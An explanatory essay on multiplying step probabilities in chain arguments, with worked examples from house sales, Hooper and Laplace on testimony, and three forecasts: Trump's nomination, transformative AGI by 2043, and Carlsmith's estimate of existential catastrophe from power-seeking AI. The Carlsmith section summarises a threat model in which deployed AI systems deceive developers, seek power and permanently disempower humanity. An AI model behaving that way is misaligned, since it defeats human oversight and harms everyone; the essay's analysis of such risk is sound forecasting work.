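# Chain arguments for low probabilities and the effect of alternative pathways

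## What a chain argument calculates

To make a chain argument, an author lists the steps an outcome requires, gives each step a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to estimate how likely the outcome is. Clergymen in England were already using this method in the 1690s, and some well-known forecasts about artificial intelligence still use it. Every probability below 100% makes the product smaller, so a long list tends to produce a very small number even when no single step looks unlikely. Critics usually dispute the probabilities rather than the multiplication, or point to a way of reaching the outcome that the list leaves out.

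A woman wants to sell her flat by the end of June. She estimates an 80% chance that a buyer makes an acceptable offer in time, a 90% chance that a bank then lends this buyer the money, and an 85% chance that, given the offer and the loan, the survey reveals nothing bad enough to end the deal. Although she considers each step likely, multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.612, so she puts her chance of selling at only about 61%.

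### The chain rule

In probability theory an event is anything that either happens or does not, such as the bank's approving the loan. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B among the cases in which A happens. As a formula:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Two events A and B are independent when P(B given A) equals P(B), meaning that learning A happened doesn't change the probability of B. Two throws of a die are an example. The bank's decision is probably not independent of the survey, because a lender also cares about the state of the building.

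Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) gives an example of events that depend on each other. Of three urns, A, B and C, two hold only white balls and one holds only black, but nobody knows which. The chance of drawing white from C is 2/3. A white ball from C means that the black urn must be A or B, which lowers the chance of drawing white from B from 2/3 to 1/2. The chance of drawing white from both is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is also the probability that A is the black urn, the only case in which both draws are white. Multiplying 2/3 by 2/3 gives 4/9, which is too high because it ignores what the first draw reveals about B.

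For three events the general rule, known as the chain rule, is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, which turns the right-hand side into P(A) × P(A and B)/P(A) × P(A and B and C)/P(A and B). Everything cancels except P(A and B and C). Longer chains work the same way, with each new step conditional on all the steps before it. If the steps are independent, their unconditional probabilities can be multiplied instead.

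The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so if a chain argument goes wrong, either its inputs are wrong or its author has misread what the product measures. It is easy to get the inputs wrong without noticing. The flat-owner's 85% has to be the chance of a clean survey given that she already has an offer and the buyer has a loan. She may well be tempted to use the share of all flats that pass their surveys, which is easier to look up but is a different number.

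### How fast products shrink

The table gives the product when every step in the chain has the same conditional probability.

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

Most people would have trouble judging intuitively whether a step has a probability of 80% or 95%. Over ten steps, using 95% instead of 80% raises the result from 11% to 60%, a factor of about 5.6. A ten-step chain has an even chance of holding only if each step has a probability of about 93%.

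The number of steps is partly up to whoever draws up the list, and it doesn't affect the result of a correct calculation. The flat-owner could split the bank's part into two steps, approving the application and releasing the money. If she does this correctly, the two conditional probabilities (95% and 94.7%, say) multiply to the original 90%, and her estimate stays at 61%. If she instead gives each new step the 90% she gave the old one, the two multiply to 81% and her estimate falls to 55%, though she has learned nothing new.

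### Necessary and optional steps

What the product measures is the probability that every listed step happens. That may or may not be the probability of the outcome. The outcome can come about in two sorts of case, which do not overlap:

P(outcome) = P(outcome, with every listed step) + P(outcome, with at least one listed step missing)

The steps suffice if the outcome follows whenever all of them happen, and in that case the first term on the right is the product. A step is necessary if the outcome cannot happen without it, and when every step is necessary, the second term is zero. The product therefore equals the probability of the outcome only when each step is necessary and all of them together suffice.

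Usually at least one of the conditions fails. The bank loan in the example is optional, because a buyer may have savings or generous parents. If the steps suffice but some are optional, the second term is above zero and the product is only a lower bound. If the steps are all necessary but the list is incomplete, the product is an upper bound. The flat-owner also needs clear legal title, for example, so her product is too high if she left that out. If a list has both defects, the product is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

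If an optional chain comes to 1%, that figure is only a lower bound on the outcome's probability, which could be 2% or 90%. Narrowing the range requires an estimate of the second term, the probability that the outcome occurs by another pathway, and multiplying the chain's steps does not provide one.

Suppose that half of the buyers whom the bank turns down find the money elsewhere, and that they are as likely as other buyers to get past the survey. This adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.034 to the flat-owner's estimate and brings it to 64.6%. She could have got the same figure by replacing "the bank lends the money", which is not necessary for a sale, with "the buyer finds the money", which is. The probability of this broader step is 95%, made up of the 90% who get a loan and half of the remaining 10%, and 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.646. Whether a step is necessary thus depends a good deal on how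 narrowly it is worded, and a narrow wording can hide other ways of completing the step. The 64.6% estimate still leaves out the possibility of selling to a second buyer after the first withdraws.

### At least one of several options

Where a step has several options, the useful quantity is the probability that at least one of them works. The simplest way to find it is to ask how they could all fail. If the options succeed or fail independently, with success probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that every one fails is the product of the failure chances, and therefore:

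P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Adding alternatives raises the total probability about as fast as adding requirements lowers it. With three independent options at 30% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With ten at 20% each, it is about 89%. The remaining 11% is the chance that all ten fail, which is 0.8¹⁰, the same as the chance that every step succeeds in the ten-step chain at 80%.

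Adding the success chances together gives too high a total, because it double-counts the cases in which two options both succeed. By that method, two throws of a coin would give a 100% chance of at least one head, and three throws 150%. Laplace worked through the two-throw case because the mathematician Jean d'Alembert had made a different mistake in it. D'Alembert reasoned that a head on the first throw ends the game, which leaves three cases (head at once, tail then head, tail then tail). He took these to be equally likely and so put the chance of a head at 2/3. But the first case has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, so the chance of a head is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The formula gives the same result, 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

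The formula depends on independence as much as a chain of plain probabilities does. If the options tend to fail together, the second factor must be the chance that option two fails given that option one has failed. This is higher than option two's ordinary failure chance, so the total is lower. The 50% in the flat example was already conditional in this way, since it described only buyers whom a bank had refused.

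### Hooper and Laplace on testimony

George Hooper's *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699) both multiplies probabilities along a chain of witnesses and combines independent alternatives. Hooper, an English churchman and Bishop of Bath and Wells, wanted to know how far one can trust a report that has passed through many people. The *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society printed the paper without his name. Edmund Gibson, the clergyman who sent it in, had religious reasons for wanting it published. In *Letter 0601* of Hans Sloane's correspondence, he complained that a recent article in the journal gave "soe much advantage to Deists and Atheists". Glenn Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, dates Hooper's rule for combining witnesses to the 1680s.

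Hooper measured certainty in money. If someone trusted to five sixths reports a gift of £1,200, the report is worth £1,000 to the recipient. If he heard the news from another man of equal credit, it is worth only five sixths of that, and each further reporter reduces it by the same factor. Hooper noticed that this is the arithmetic of compound interest. At 6% interest, a sum payable in twelve years is worth half as much today. Likewise, if each reporter passes on 100/106 of the certainty he received, half of it is lost after twelve reporters, and if each passes on 100/101, half is lost after seventy.

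A different rule applies to witnesses who agree without having conferred. If each has a credibility of 5/6, the first leaves 1/6 of certainty missing and the second supplies 5/6 of that, which brings the total to 35/36. Ten witnesses with a credibility of 1/2 each give 1023/1024. For twenty such witnesses, Hooper claimed odds of over two million to one, but the correct odds are about one million to one. In modern notation, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) gives the rule for a line of two witnesses as p₁p₂ and the rule for two agreeing witnesses as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

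The first of those formulas has the same limitation that makes an optional chain a lower bound. In Shafer's reading, p₁p₂ is the degree of belief that the testimony supports, and the remainder is uncommitted. The remainder is not evidence that the event failed to happen, because an unreliable witness can still be right. Hooper was less careful and treated it as an even bet whether the report was true once the product had fallen to a half.

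Laplace made the same move in his chapter on general principles. He imagined twenty witnesses in a line, each reliable nine times in ten, and put the probability of the event they report at less than 1/8 (0.9 to the twentieth power is 0.122). He compared the loss to light fading through successive panes of glass, and complained that historians had not paid it enough attention. But in his later chapter on testimony, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* has a more exact treatment. There the report concerns a number drawn from an urn of n numbers, and a witness who departs from the truth picks one of the others at random. The fact has a probability of 1/n before anyone testifies. What a line of r witnesses, each with veracity v, adds to this is

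((n − 1)/n) × (v − (1 − v)/(n − 1))ʳ

and as the line grows this addition shrinks towards zero. The total shrinks towards 1/n. With an endless supply of numbers in the urn, 1/n is zero and the simple product is correct. With only two numbers, twenty witnesses at nine in ten leave a probability of about 50.6%, where the simple product gives 12%. The difference comes from cases that the product ignores: one witness reports the wrong number, a later one misreports the misreport, and the right number comes out at the end of the line after all.

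Laplace's answer for agreeing witnesses also differs from Hooper's. Suppose two witnesses with veracities of 9/10 and 7/10 both report that the same number was drawn from an urn. Hooper's rule gives 97%, whatever the subject of their testimony. Laplace got 2079/2080 if the urn held a hundred numbers, but only 21/22, about 95%, if it held two. This is because two lying witnesses must agree when there is only one wrong number to name, but will seldom choose the same one out of ninety-nine. Hooper calculated the chance, before either witness spoke, that at least one was reliable, whereas Laplace also took their agreement into account.

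Hooper's last proposition combined his two rules. He supposed that an oral tradition passes to a new teller every twenty years and loses about an eighteenth of its credit each time, so that a single line of tellers retains half after 240 years. If ten separate lines agree, the at-least-one rule raises the credit to 1023/1024. This result requires the lines to be separate all the way back. If they all start from one man who was mistaken, they will still agree, but their agreement is no stronger evidence than his word alone. Laplace similarly required that the witnesses in his own calculation have no secret agreement.

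## Three forecasts built as chains

Hooper and Laplace could choose how reliable their imaginary witnesses were, but forecasters have to estimate the probability of every step in a chain, and they seldom learn which estimates were wrong. In the summer of 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six steps Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Trump won it within a year, so Silver learned of his errors sooner than most forecasters do.

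### Trump's nomination

Trump already led the Republican polls in August 2015, but Nate Silver, the editor of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, expected the lead to collapse. His article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" listed six stages Trump would have to get through: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying the six chances gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, so Silver put Trump's chance of the nomination at no more than about 2%.

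Each stage was a way the campaign could fail. Trump first had to hold the public's attention in a field of seventeen candidates. He then had to survive the period when voters look harder at a candidate's weaknesses, and do well in the two states that vote first. As rivals dropped out, he would need a wider following and an organisation that could collect convention delegates state by state. At the end, party leaders might still do everything they could to stop him. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, the early analysis followed the theory in the book *The Party Decides* that a nominee must be electable and share the party's positions. Trump seemed to meet neither condition. Silver's team compared him to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose support had not lasted.

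Trump kept his lead through the autumn. In December Silver added a note to the article saying the hardest hurdles were still to come. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver had raised his estimate to 12 or 13% by early January. Trump came second in Iowa, won New Hampshire and kept winning as the field shrank. By late March he had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, put his chance of the nomination at 75%. In early May he held about half of the pledged delegates, against 29% for Ted Cruz, his closest rival, according to ThinkAdvisor (2016). He then won Indiana, Cruz withdrew, and Silver wrote that Trump was going to be the nominee. The endgame never took place, because Trump had collected enough delegates to leave party leaders nothing to contest.

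In Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, Peter Bruce called the choice of six stages arbitrary, since four stages at 50% would have given 6% and seven would have given less than 1%. He also objected that two possible outcomes need not be equally likely. In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) argued that every candidate faced a similar series of hurdles, so Silver's reasoning would give each of them 2%. Seventeen candidates at 1.6% each add up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win.

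The Bar-Yams' argument shows that six coin tosses cannot be a general model of a nomination contest, but it is weaker against Silver's specific figure for Trump. Silver thought the party would resist Trump more than it would resist an ordinary candidate, and another candidate could have held most of the missing 73% of the probability. The Bar-Yams reply that the other candidates had the harder task because Trump led them in the polls.

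Bruce and the Bar-Yams both took Silver to be treating the stages as independent. But the 50% figures could also have been conditional, each assuming that Trump had survived the earlier stages. In that case Silver multiplied correctly, though he may not have believed the numbers. They implied that Trump would have a 6% chance of the nomination if he got through the first two stages, and at most a 25% chance after four. Silver's own estimate in January, before anyone had voted, was already twice the 6% figure, and the market price in March was three times the 25% figure.

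The gap in March is stronger evidence against the chain than the nomination itself, but it isn't conclusive. Traders knew how large Trump's victories had been and which rivals were left, whereas the 25% had to cover every way of passing four stages, including narrow ones that would have left him weak. Still, someone in August who thought carefully about a Trump who had survived until late March would probably have given him more than a one-in-four chance.

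In mid-May, Silver told CNN that his early scepticism had been fair, and gave his first estimate as 5% (Washington Times, 2016). A few days later he accepted that he had made a mistake, writing in a long post-mortem that "We didn't just get unlucky" (quoted in Business Insider). He mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model for the early forecasts. FiveThirtyEight had instead expressed "subjective odds" as percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. The modern nomination process goes back only to 1972 and the data on it are patchy, so history suggested that Trump was an underdog but could not justify a figure as low as 2%. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) mentions Silver's claim that he should have started from 10 to 12%.

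Silver also thought he had learned too much from an earlier episode. In the 2012 race he had criticised experts for dismissing Herman Cain too confidently, and a month later Cain dropped out. Silver then dismissed Trump too confidently himself. He warned that commentators might now overrate the next candidate who resembled Trump. The Bar-Yams complained that he never discussed what they saw as the real flaw, which was ignoring how success at one stage helps a candidate at the next.

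### What one surprise shows about a 2% forecast

The post-mortem is largely right that a single nomination is a poor test of a probability. Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, so 2% could have been a good estimate in August 2015 even though Trump won the nomination.

Trump's nomination is still some evidence for estimates higher than 2%, but it can't show which higher estimate was right. Suppose someone had considered 2% and 12% equally plausible. The nomination was six times as likely if 12% was correct, so after the event she should favour 12% by six to one. Similarly, the result favours a forecast of 50% over 2% by twenty-five to one, and it favours a forecast of 100% even more strongly, even if that forecast came from a Trump supporter who is always sure of victory.

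Checking whether a forecaster's 2% means 2% requires many of his forecasts at that level. If he made fifty, on separate questions, and all were accurate, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the events happened, so one surprise would not suggest that his forecasts were wrong. Six surprises would, because accurate forecasts would produce that many in fewer than one in a thousand such sets. It also matters how the test case was chosen. People discuss Silver's 2% because Trump won, and they mostly forget 2% forecasts for candidates who lost. Choosing forecasts because they failed makes any forecaster look bad.

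The stages of a chain offer more to check than its final product does. Silver named six stages, and on the conditional reading he had given Trump no more than even odds of passing each one that Trump went on to pass. The chance of passing four was therefore at most 1/16. This again could have been bad luck, but the stages were passed one at a time, and each pass gave Silver a reason to recheck his numbers for the remaining stages. *Did data journalism lose*, an article on the same Princeton election site as Wang's, suggests that a careful observer could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016.

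### Transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used a longer chain and defended it in much more detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do the full range of things people can do. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote the essay for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They estimated the probability of AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, while the contest judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

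The forecast depends heavily on the definition of AGI. The contest defined it as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI", set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including robot bodies and a share of the training cost, and required the systems to be in large-scale use before the deadline. A machine as intelligent as a person that wrote bestsellers and advised governments would not count if it took enormous computing resources to run. Nor would robots that could do most manual work but cost more than low-paid workers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected impressive progress of this kind by 2043 and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

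The forecast has ten steps. Each probability is conditional on the steps above it succeeding, and the last column shows the cumulative probability after each step.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Main reason | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody knows how to do it | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | Many skills take people years of practice, and simulating that practice is hard | 24% |
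| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Computing as much as a brain does would have to become about 100,000 times cheaper | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Robots are far worse than human bodies, though improving | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Easy if AGI needs 100,000 silicon wafers, almost impossible if it needs a billion | 1.1% |
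| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Threats to jobs and national security would push governments to act | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | Advanced but expensive AI may warn people to slow down | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | China may invade Taiwan, and AGI could give rival powers reasons to attack | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Engineered pandemics become more likely as biotechnology spreads | 0.42% |
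| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | A severe depression has a 10% chance in twenty years, and half would cause too long a delay | 0.40% |

The 60% estimate for algorithms rests on a survey of tasks that seemed easier than AGI but that researchers still had not solved in 2023. Walking robots struggled to match insects. After a decade, a project to simulate a worm with 302 neurons had not made the simulated worm crawl or eat. Companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars without replacing taxi drivers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would surpass radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, but seven years later there was a shortage of radiologists. As grounds for optimism, the authors cited the twenty years still available and recent inventions such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but they found it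 hard to justify an estimate of 80% or more.

Their second step concerns the speed of learning. A cook who makes a hundred soufflés in turn can improve the recipe after each one, but a machine that bakes all hundred at once must use the original recipe for every one. The authors estimated that people learn skilled work through twenty to thirty years of such trial and error. A machine that learned at the same pace would miss the deadline, so AGI by 2043 would need a shortcut, such as realistic simulations, huge records of people at work, or many machines that share what they learn. The authors thought one of these might succeed, but that this was less likely than not.

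The lowest figure, 16%, comes from a calculation with many branches. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second and that a machine doing the same would have cost about $1 million an hour to run in 2023. They didn't assume that AGI needs a brain's worth of computing. They divided the possibilities into ten levels, from 100,000 times less than a brain to 100,000 times more, and gave each a 10% chance. For hardware they gave a 50% chance of a tenfold gain in computing per dollar, 40% for a hundredfold gain, 6% for a thousandfold gain and 2% for more. If a tenfold gain makes only the lowest level cheap enough, a hundredfold gain the lowest two and so on, the total is:

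0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.156

This step can happen in more than one way, just as the flat buyer could get the money in more than one way. Better chips or better algorithms can each make up for disappointing progress in the other.

### The authors' defence and the overlap between their steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the criticism that "any framework that multiplies ten probabilities together is almost fated to produce low odds". They wrote that their framework would be unfair if it ignored parallel paths to the outcome or used unconditional probabilities where the calculation calls for conditional ones, but they denied making either mistake.

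They argued that the steps are generic enough to cover parallel paths. "Researchers invent the algorithms", for example, doesn't specify which algorithms. Their narrowest assumption is that AGI will run on transistors, the switches in today's chips, and they gave many pages of reasons why no replacement could take over in twenty years. They also said their probabilities differ from the ones they would give without assuming the earlier steps. In a world on its way to transformative AGI, they expected companies to build chip factories much faster than now, which raises the probability of that step. They also expected more regulation, more danger of war and a higher risk of engineered pandemics, which lowers the probability of other steps. Conditioning can therefore lower the probabilities of later steps as well as raise them, though readers sometimes assume it can only raise them. They acknowledged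 in a footnote that the order of the steps is debatable, but any order is valid if each probability assumes the steps before it.

A more damaging objection is that the first step already contains part of the later ones. The evidence for the 60% consists largely of projects that took too long, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain the delays in self-driving partly by the slow and expensive feedback that cars get from real roads. But slow feedback is the subject of the second step, which removes 60% of the remaining probability. When critics asked what the first figure meant, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that it was the chance of having algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. If "realistic" means fast enough for the deadline, the second step is redundant, and dropping it raises the product from 0.4% to 1.0%. If it also means cheap enough,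 the third step is redundant too, and the product is 6.2%. Some double counting seems likely, but the second reading is too generous, since an amount of computing can be realistic for a rich laboratory and still cost far more than $25 an hour.

The date of the first step also matters. In the same exchange, the authors agreed that slow learning would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed, because there would be time to train it before 2043. If AGI arrived in 2038, only a few years would remain to train it. The 40% must therefore be an average over all the dates when suitable algorithms might appear, and few readers can judge that directly. The steps about wars and depressions are hard to judge for the same reason, because a war in 2041 matters less if most of the work is finished by 2035.

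Critics also thought the chain required too many separate successes. Suppose five independent scores each have an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is 1/32, but if success depends only on an above-average total, and the scores follow a bell curve, the chance is 1/2. Very efficient algorithms could similarly reduce the need for cheaper chips and new factories. The authors answered that their method did not require separate successes, and they were right about the cost step, where the calculation lets algorithms and hardware compensate for each other. It is harder to tell how far their figures for robots, factories and learning speed allow for such trade-offs.

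### How far the 0.4% moves

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. Halving each step's chance of failure is one way to test this. The ten probabilities become 80, 70, 58, 80, 73, 85, 95, 85, 95 and 97.5%, and their product rises to about 12%, thirty times the original answer and just inside the judges' range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would reject some of these figures, including the 80% for algorithms, but a reader somewhat more optimistic than they were at every step might accept all ten.

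Disagreeing about one step has much less effect. Raising the 16% to 100% lifts the product to only 2.5%, and raising any other single step does less. If all five derailment steps were certain to go well, the product would be 1.1%. The authors described their low result as robust to responsible disagreement about the individual numbers. But optimism and pessimism about technology tend to affect many estimates at once, so changing one number at a time understates how much reasonable people can differ.

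The deadline is still years away, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but the chain implies how much the forecast should change if a step succeeds. News that the right algorithms would certainly arrive in time should raise it from 0.4% to 0.67%. Adding fast learning raises it to 1.7%, and adding low running costs raises it to 10%. Anyone who accepts the ten numbers but would jump to 30% on news about the algorithms alone is not treating the later numbers as conditional on the earlier steps.

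### Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a chain to estimate the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and so destroy most of the value its future could have had. He was worried about what he called APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain by having power over people.

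Carlsmith gave a 65% probability to such systems becoming possible and affordable by 2070, based on his forecast of AI progress, other research at Open Philanthropy and expert opinion. Given that, he put the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%, because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many jobs. He left the other 20% mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same work.

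The third premise is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this 40%. Developers train AI by selecting for good measured behaviour, and they don't directly control or understand the goals that result. On the other hand, he thought that training against visible power-seeking might work well, that tests would catch many problems, and that successful deception by an AI system was a fairly specific behaviour. He then gave a 65% chance that some deployed systems would seek power with serious results, such as $1 trillion of damage. He argued that less careful developers would use the systems anyway and put pressure on others to follow, although warnings from smaller accidents might prompt a response in time.

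A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and very far from the end of human control. For the remaining distance, the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, he gave 40%. Finally he gave 95% to this being an existential catastrophe, and said he had not thought about that number very much. The result is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not revise the individual premises there, but raising only the two 40% premises to 57% is enough to double the product, to 10.4%. In 2021 he had tried low and high values for all the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

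### Carlsmith's own warnings

Carlsmith listed three problems with his method before he gave any numbers. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true and to adjust the probabilities of the later ones enough. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the result. The conclusion can also be true even if some of the premises are false.

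He conceded the last point and called estimates based on his premises lower bounds. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one even though it was unattractive. Systems that fall short of his definition might also seek power. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases, though he called this adjustment especially unprincipled. He thought a small addition was enough because he would worry much less if he learned that one of the premises was false. The addition covers only power-seeking by AI, so the estimate still excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

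To reduce the effect of the number of premises, Carlsmith wrote a shorter version with three. He assigned 65% to APS systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to deployed systems then causing the catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%. The shorter version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every case the longer one does and some others. Its probability should therefore be at least the original 5.1%, but it is slightly lower. Carlsmith said that small differences were noise, but this one shows how difficult it is to keep two sets of conditional estimates consistent. He didn't claim much for the exercise, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

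He also restated the argument as a list of six ways things could go well: a 35% chance that APS systems are not feasible, then a 20% chance that nobody has strong incentives to build them, and so on. The probability that at least one of the six occurs is 95%. This follows from the same numbers, but a reader may react differently to six hopeful possibilities than to six conditions for disaster.

Two of his doubts were separate from the premises. The whole scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also noted that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. The first doubt is a reason to lower his estimate, and the second is a reason to think he might not notice if it was too high. Multiplying the probabilities cannot correct for either doubt, and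 he tried to allow for both when choosing the probabilities.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that AI endangers humanity, used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He objected that people can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages and multiplying their probabilities, including things that later happen. He blamed several errors that tend to occur together.

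One mistake is to estimate the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had already beaten most of his rivals. Silver certainly knew to condition on the earlier steps, but Yudkowsky thought that people who know this still adjust too little, because imagining a success changes their minds less than seeing it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote out which of their estimates they had adjusted and in which direction, and Carlsmith marked each premise as conditional on the ones before. This keeps them from forgetting to adjust, but they could still adjust too little.

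A chain forecast can also go wrong by neglecting alternative pathways. Silver's sixth stage turned out to be unnecessary. Carlsmith identified routes that his chain missed and raised his estimate slightly to account for them, so on this point critics can dispute only the size of the increase. The ten steps to AGI are broad enough to cover many technologies, but the debate over learning speed suggests that at least one step is not always necessary.

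Yudkowsky's third point is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Silver gave none of his six stages more than 50%. Four of Carlsmith's six premises lie between 40% and 65%, and six of the ten steps in the AGI forecast lie between 40% and 70%. People who choose middling numbers out of caution would produce this pattern, but so would people who are really unsure, so the pattern alone doesn't show that anyone avoided extremes. Avoiding high numbers would have distorted a forecast of Trump's nomination in March 2016, when the market price put his chance at 75%. That required something like an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then winning at the convention. Someone who had read about overconfidence might have thought both figures too high and replaced each with 50%, which would have cut the total to 25%.

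Finally, a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages. Readers may accept them because a long list looks rigorous. Those who have learned about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, may be especially willing, because they have been taught to distrust stories with many conditions. Yudkowsky advised giving up the method altogether, since even Silver had not managed to use it safely.

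Carlsmith replied to this line of criticism in his report that bias in one method of estimation does not show that another is better, and that someone who estimates the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, may overlook how many things it requires. For this reason, he thought expanding his own argument into more premises could be useful. Some outcomes do need many things to go right. To win a lottery in which six numbers are drawn from 49, a player must match all six, and the probability is 6/49 × 5/48 × 4/47 × 3/46 × 2/45 × 1/44, or about one in 14 million. The product is correct because every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Anyone who alleges the multiple-stage fallacy therefore has to identify a wrong probability or a missing route to the outcome.

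## Dependence between steps and uncertainty about their probabilities

Forecasters often get step probabilities wrong because they judge a later step without considering what they would learn about the world if the earlier steps succeeded. If three steps have already gone well, the fourth is usually more likely to succeed than it seems today, so multiplying today's probabilities gives too low a product.

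### Early success as evidence

A developer needs permits from six departments of the same city, and she doesn't know whether the mayor wants her building. If he does, each department has a 90% chance of approving it. If he doesn't, the chance is 10%. She considers the two cases equally likely, so each permit on its own has a chance of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. Multiplying the six 50% chances together gives 1.6%.

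Her real chance of getting all six permits is 26.6%, seventeen times the naive product. This is the average of her chances under a friendly mayor (0.9⁶, or 53%) and a hostile one (one in a million).

The chain rule gives the same answer if she updates after every permit. An approval is nine times as likely under a friendly mayor, so each one multiplies the odds that he is friendly by nine.

| Permit | Chance that the mayor is friendly, given the earlier permits | Chance of this permit | Product so far |
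|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 99.86% | 89.9% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 90% | 29.5% |
| 6 | 99.998% | 90% | 26.6% |

Most of what she learns comes from the first permit. After two, she can be almost sure about the mayor, and the remaining risk is the ordinary 10% at each department.

How much this matters depends on how much the chance of getting each permit differs between a friendly mayor and a hostile one. If it were 60% under a friendly mayor and 40% under a hostile one, the chance of getting all six would be only 2.5%. With 70% and 30% it would be 5.9%, and with 80% and 20% it would be 13%. At the other extreme, suppose the jelly beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, with each case equally likely. The chance of drawing a hundred blue ones in a row is 1/3, because the first bean determines the colour of the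 rest.

The developer might also have no idea how often this city approves anything, and consider every approval rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If each earlier permit has been approved, her chances for the six permits are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on up to 6/7, following Laplace's rule of succession. The six fractions multiply to 1/7, or 14%. In all these cases the steps share one unknown success rate, and the chance that all six succeed is the average of that rate's sixth power. This is never lower than the sixth power of the average rate, which is the naive product.

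### Why imagined success teaches too little

*Multiple stage fallacy*, a page that sets out Yudkowsky's argument, suggests that a kind of reverse hindsight bias explains why people adjust too little for successes they only imagine. Hindsight bias makes an event look predictable once it has happened. In the reverse case, people fail to see in advance how much a surprise would change their minds.

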